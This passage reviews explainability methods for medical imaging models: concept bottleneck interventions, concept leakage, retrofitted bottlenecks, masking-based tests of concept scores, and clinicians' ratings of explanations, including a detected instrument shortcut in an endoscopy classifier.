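The model was a ResNet152 that sorted endoscopy images into "normal" and "abnormal". The team trained and tested it on 9,542 images from HyperKvasir and added some everyday photographs to the normal class. Early versions reacted to black corners and bright reflections, so the team cropped the images and evened out the contrast. Accuracy was 95.3% on held-out images and 88.0% on 100 images from other collections.

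The doctors, who all knew something about machine learning, answered nine written questions. They gave their opinion of each kind of explanation, said which they preferred and whether they wanted several at once, and tried to recognise the unlabelled prototypes as medical findings. The table shows how many doctors had each overall impression.

| Explanation | Positive | Mixed | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
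| Grad-CAM maps | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| CRP maps of single units | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| TCAV scores for "polyp" and "instrument" | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| PCX prototype plots | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Tables of prototypes and concepts | 4 | 0 | 1 |

In each of the last two rows, one of the four positive ratings was for model development only. Four doctors wanted some explanation, but each gave a different preference. The fifth wanted none during a procedure. Several thought the CRP maps contained too much information for clinical use. They recognised most of the prototypes, although the example images were too small to study in detail.

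The doctors also noticed that the prototype plot separated polyps stained with blue dye from other polyps, which they saw as a possible fault. One doctor explained that software often performs poorly when a polyp's appearance changes during a procedure and may treat one polyp as several.

The CRP maps showed a more serious problem that the TCAV scores did not. The TCAV score for "polyp" was 1 for abnormal images and 0 for normal ones, and "instrument" had no significant effect, as the doctors expected. But in the CRP maps, an instrument unit had positive relevance for "normal". When the researchers pasted instruments into images that had none, accuracy on abnormal images fell from 94.3% to 78.3%, while accuracy on normal images rose from 94.9% to 96.7%. The pasted instruments may have hidden some polyps, so the drop probably overstates the model's reliance on instruments. It is still plausible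 that the model uses instruments as evidence that an image is normal, because insertion tubes in HyperKvasir appear mainly in images without disease.

The CRP maps that exposed the shortcut received the fewest positive ratings, while three of the five doctors liked the TCAV scores that missed it. CRP was also limited with bright white instruments, for which no instrument unit ranked among the most relevant.

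### Concept bottleneck models

A doctor who disagrees with one of these explanations can ignore the diagnosis but cannot correct the model's reasoning. A concept bottleneck model lets the doctor correct it, but such models are still rare in cancer imaging. In *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues (2026) reviewed 371 studies published up to 2024 and found only seven that used concept-, prototype- or causal-based methods.

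A concept bottleneck model works in two steps, and a doctor can step in between them:

1. A concept predictor, usually a neural network, gives each named concept a score between 0 and 1.
2. A label predictor, often a linear formula, computes the diagnosis from those scores alone.
3. If a score is wrong, the doctor overwrites it and the label predictor runs again. This is called an intervention.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, describe three ways to train the two parts. In independent training, the label predictor learns from the true concept labels. In sequential training, it learns from the scores of a finished concept predictor. In joint training, both parts learn together by minimising

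λ · concept error + diagnosis error.

A small λ gives the network little reason to predict the concepts accurately.

In an invented model for pneumothorax, the two concepts are "drain present" and "lung edge visible", which refers to the outline of the collapsed lung. The label predictor is

score = 3 · drain + 2 · lung edge − 1.5,

and a positive score means pneumothorax. For one X-ray, the concept predictor returns 0.9 for the drain and 0.3 for the lung edge.

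| Intervention | Drain | Lung edge | Score | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.8 | pneumothorax |
| Drain set to 0 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.9 | no pneumothorax |
| Lung edge set to 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 3.2 | pneumothorax |
| Both | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | pneumothorax |

Setting the drain concept to zero flips the diagnosis. If the X-ray does show a drain, this edit tests what the model would predict without one, and the auditor doesn't have to paint the drain out of the image. The flip shows that the diagnosis depends on the treatment. The weight of 3 already shows that the model uses drains, but the test also shows that the drain decides this particular case.

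### Corrections that make a diagnosis worse

The same edit can also be a correction. Suppose the patient has an untreated pneumothorax, and the model has mistaken a wire for a drain and missed the lung edge. The true values are 0 for the drain and 1 for the lung edge. The model's first diagnosis was right only because these two mistakes cancelled out. If a doctor corrects only the drain, the model misses the pneumothorax. Correcting the lung edge as well restores the right diagnosis.

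Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, measured how often correcting only some concepts increases prediction error. They used photographs of 200 bird species and 80 sets of 50 concepts, and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. Although they had trained the models to do well once every concept was correct, 91.2% of the orders at some point raised the average prediction error above its level before any correction. The largest increase was small, averaging 0.0054. Adding a training penalty for harmful steps reduced the share of such orders to 51.4% and the largest increase to 0.0004.

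Less harm does not necessarily mean better corrections, because a model that ignored every correction would do no harm. Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, repeated the bird experiment with 80 new concept sets. In all of them, the penalty reduced harm but increased the prediction error, mostly before any correction. Harm is the increase over the uncorrected error, so a model with worse initial predictions can appear safer.

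Lai and colleagues found a related problem in breast ultrasound. Their concepts were six descriptors, such as a lesion's shape and margin, based on BI-RADS, the standard vocabulary for breast imaging. They compared models trained on the average effect of corrections with models trained on the worst effect, giving both the same starting predictions. Training on the worst effect reduced the harm from corrections in all 21 comparisons, but it reduced the benefit by more each time. In one dataset, harm fell by 0.039 and benefit by 0.073.

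These models predicted the concepts poorly, and models that predict them better might respond differently. On a held-out set of 146 patients, the difference was in the same direction but was not significant. The corrections came from existing annotations, so the experiment does not show which concepts a busy radiologist would choose to correct.

### Concept leakage

Interventions can also fail because of concept leakage, in which concept scores carry hidden information about the label or about other concepts. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not on the concept list, so the model may learn to encode signs of spread in the tumour grade score.

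Suppose a model gives high-grade tumours a grade score of 0.6 without metastases and 0.9 with them. It recommends whole-body treatment when the score is above 0.75. A pathologist sees a score of 0.6 for a tumour they know is high-grade and changes it to 1. The correction is accurate, but the model now recommends whole-body treatment for a patient without metastases. Measuring concept accuracy would not reveal the problem, because both 0.6 and 0.9 count as "high grade".

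*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as

I = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c),

where H is the uncertainty about the label y, c is the yes-or-no concept and ĉ is the model's score. If half of the patients with high-grade tumours have metastases, knowing only the grade leaves one bit of uncertainty about their treatment. The score removes all of it, so the leakage among these patients is one bit. Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 would prevent this leakage, but the model could then no longer tell the two groups apart.

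Leakage is more likely when the concept list is incomplete or λ is small. In a simple test by Parisini and colleagues, the label was positive if either of two concepts was present. With λ = 0.01, the scores for the first concept followed the label more closely than they followed the concept itself.

A list of valid concepts does not rule out a shortcut. A chest X-ray model could encode a hospital tag in small variations of its "lung edge" score, and an auditor who read only the concept names and weights would miss this.

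Some researchers defend leakage because models with incomplete concept lists are often inaccurate without it. In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), Espinosa Zarlenga proposed two conditions under which leakage should be harmless. Roughly, the model must keep all the information relevant to the label, and the information about each concept must stay in that concept's representation. Verghese and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, later proved that these conditions are not enough. They constructed cases that come arbitrarily close to meeting both conditions, but in which correcting a concept increases the error by an arbitrarily large amount.

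Leakage also makes it harder to interpret an intervention that has little effect. In *Interpretable polyp classification via end-to-end Concept Bottleneck Models with vision-language concept alignment*, researchers set one concept score at a time to zero, and the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, never moved more than one percentage point from its original 93.79%. They conclude that the model combines many features, as endoscopists do. But the result would look the same if many of the concept scores leaked the label, since the remaining scores could make up for any one that was removed. The researchers call the edits functional probes rather than causal tests because a score of zero may be unlike anything the model saw in training.

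### Fitting a bottleneck to an existing encoder

Most models used in hospitals have no concept bottleneck. In *Beyond Explanation*, Thapa, Quest and colleagues (2026) add one to a model that has already been trained. They keep the encoder, which turns an image into an embedding, and discard the final classifier. A linear map with a constant term converts the embedding into the embedding space of BiomedCLIP, a foundation model trained on medical images and text. This lets them score the image for concepts described in words, and a new linear classifier computes the diagnosis from those scores.

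The team tested this on ovarian ultrasound from the Mayo Clinic, with 34 concepts such as fluid in the abdomen and solid parts in a cyst, and on 1,000 chest X-rays from CheXpert, with ten concepts taken from radiology reports. For each wrong diagnosis, a program ranks the concepts by the size of their gradients. It sets the top concept to 0 and then to 1, then tries every combination of 0 and 1 for the top two, and so on until the diagnosis becomes correct. The team used the successful edits as extra training examples for the new classifier and left the encoder and the map unchanged.

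| Test images | Accuracy with original encoder, no bottleneck | Bottleneck | Bottleneck after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound, same source as training | 89.0% | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| Ultrasound, different source | 73.0% | 74.0% | 75.3% |
| CheXpert | 53.7% | 57.0% | 59.0% |

Fine-tuning had little effect. On the 644 ultrasound samples from a different source, it produced about eight more correct diagnoses. Thapa and colleagues collected the edits from held-out data but do not make clear whether that data was separate from the test images, so the gains may be overstated.

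They present case studies in which changing concepts they considered irrelevant corrected a diagnosis of an ovarian mass or a chest X-ray. They did not count how often this happened or test the models on images in which a known shortcut no longer matched the label. A changed diagnosis also shows only that the new classifier responds to a concept, not that the response is invalid.

The concept scores may be unreliable. When the team classified the X-rays by matching the converted embeddings directly to text, accuracy was 33.3%, compared with about 20% expected from guessing among five findings. Accuracy was similarly low for the unmodified text-and-image model, at 33.9%, so the map lost little information.

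Even a thorough audit of this bottleneck would not cover the original classifier, because the two share an encoder but compute the diagnosis differently. The original chest X-ray classifier detected 5% of the cases of consolidation (fluid or other material filling part of the lung), while the bottleneck detected 71%. Their outputs must therefore have differed on at least 66% of those cases.

Either the original classifier or the new one can have a shortcut that the other lacks. The original may use a hospital tag that the encoder detects but none of the ten concepts represents. The new classifier may learn to rely on a concept that the original ignored. An auditor can use the bottleneck to find possible shortcuts, but then has to edit the images and run the original classifier on them to test whether it uses those shortcuts.

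### Testing concept scores by masking the image

An auditor can also check whether a concept score responds to the right part of the image. *ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) does this for any system that produces concept scores, without access to the system's internals. The researchers tested it on 40 retinal photographs with three concepts: lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc. They compared MedSAM, which outlines structures in medical images, with Qwen2.5-VL, which answers written questions about images.

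The program divides each photograph into about seven regions, blacks out 50 different combinations of them, and records how much each concept score changes. It then fits a second, simpler model that predicts these changes from the list of blacked-out regions, which shows how much each region matters for each concept. The fit gives more weight to altered images that remain similar to the original. The weight is exp(−d²/σ²), where d is the distance between the two images' embeddings and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as d grows.

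For MedSAM, this simpler model explained 85% of the variation in the changes, compared with 51% for Qwen2.5-VL. But a good fit does not mean that the concept depends on the right evidence. In one dataset's photographs, the simpler model explained 89% of the variation in MedSAM's lesion score, yet the regions it ranked as important matched the reference labels with an AUC of only 0.18. The AUC for MedSAM's lesion score was below 0.5, worse than random, in all four datasets.

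The strongest evidence of faithfulness was for blood vessels in Qwen2.5-VL. The score changed more when the program masked more of the vessels, with correlations of about 0.6 to 0.7. However, vessels cross most of the retina, so masking more vessels usually means masking more of the whole picture. With only seven regions, the test may not show whether the score changed because of the vessels or because of the total area masked.

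Mollapour and colleagues also added a date or an NHS logo to the photographs, similar to the hospital tags in earlier experiments. They measured the overlap between the important regions before and after the change, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (no change). Adding a date barely changed MedSAM's explanation for the optic disc, with overlaps of 0.96 to 0.98, but adding the logo reduced the overlap for blood vessels to between 0.25 and 0.43. Auditors therefore can't assume that a concept with a valid name is unaffected by irrelevant marks.

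Neither system made a diagnosis in these tests, so the results do not show whether a logo would change one. No clinicians took part. The team also tried Google's Gemini but had to leave it out, apparently because so many altered images triggered the provider's usage restrictions. Auditors of other commercial models may have the same problem.

### A radiologist's ratings of maps and concepts

In *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection*, Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025) asked a radiologist to compare attribution maps with concept explanations. They built one of the concept models themselves. XpertXAI is a concept bottleneck model with 17 concepts that a radiologist chose, such as "mass", "nodule" and "enlarged heart", and it shows the two highest-scoring concepts as its explanation. They trained the concept predictor and the label predictor independently,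 so training doesn't reward the concept predictor for leaking the label.

One radiologist with more than ten years of experience scored the explanations for 60 chest X-rays, 40 with lung cancer and 20 healthy, from 0 (clinically irrelevant) to 3 (fully relevant). The maps from LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM mostly scored 0, and the radiologist noted that they often highlighted clear areas of the lung or places outside it. XpertXAI scored 3 on every healthy X-ray and on most of those with cancer. Its main fault was confusing masses with nodules. XCBs, a bottleneck model that finds its own concepts, did well on the X-rays with cancer but often reported irrelevant findings in healthy patients.

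The authors' stake in XpertXAI matters because one person gave all the scores and could easily tell from the format which method had produced each explanation. According to the paper, a consultant radiologist chose the concepts and a consultant radiologist scored the results. If this was the same person, XpertXAI had the advantage of using the scorer's own vocabulary. For healthy patients, its only concept was "unremarkable", which practically restates the diagnosis.

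The scores also measure plausibility rather than faithfulness. The maps explained a separate InceptionV3 network, whose F1 score was 0.740, compared with 0.866 for XpertXAI. If that network relied on features outside the lungs, a faithful map would still have scored 0. A high concept score shows that XpertXAI detected a mass, but not that its label predictor, a decision tree, used the mass in its diagnosis. Rafferty and colleagues could have checked this by setting "mass" to zero and running the tree again, but they report no interventions.
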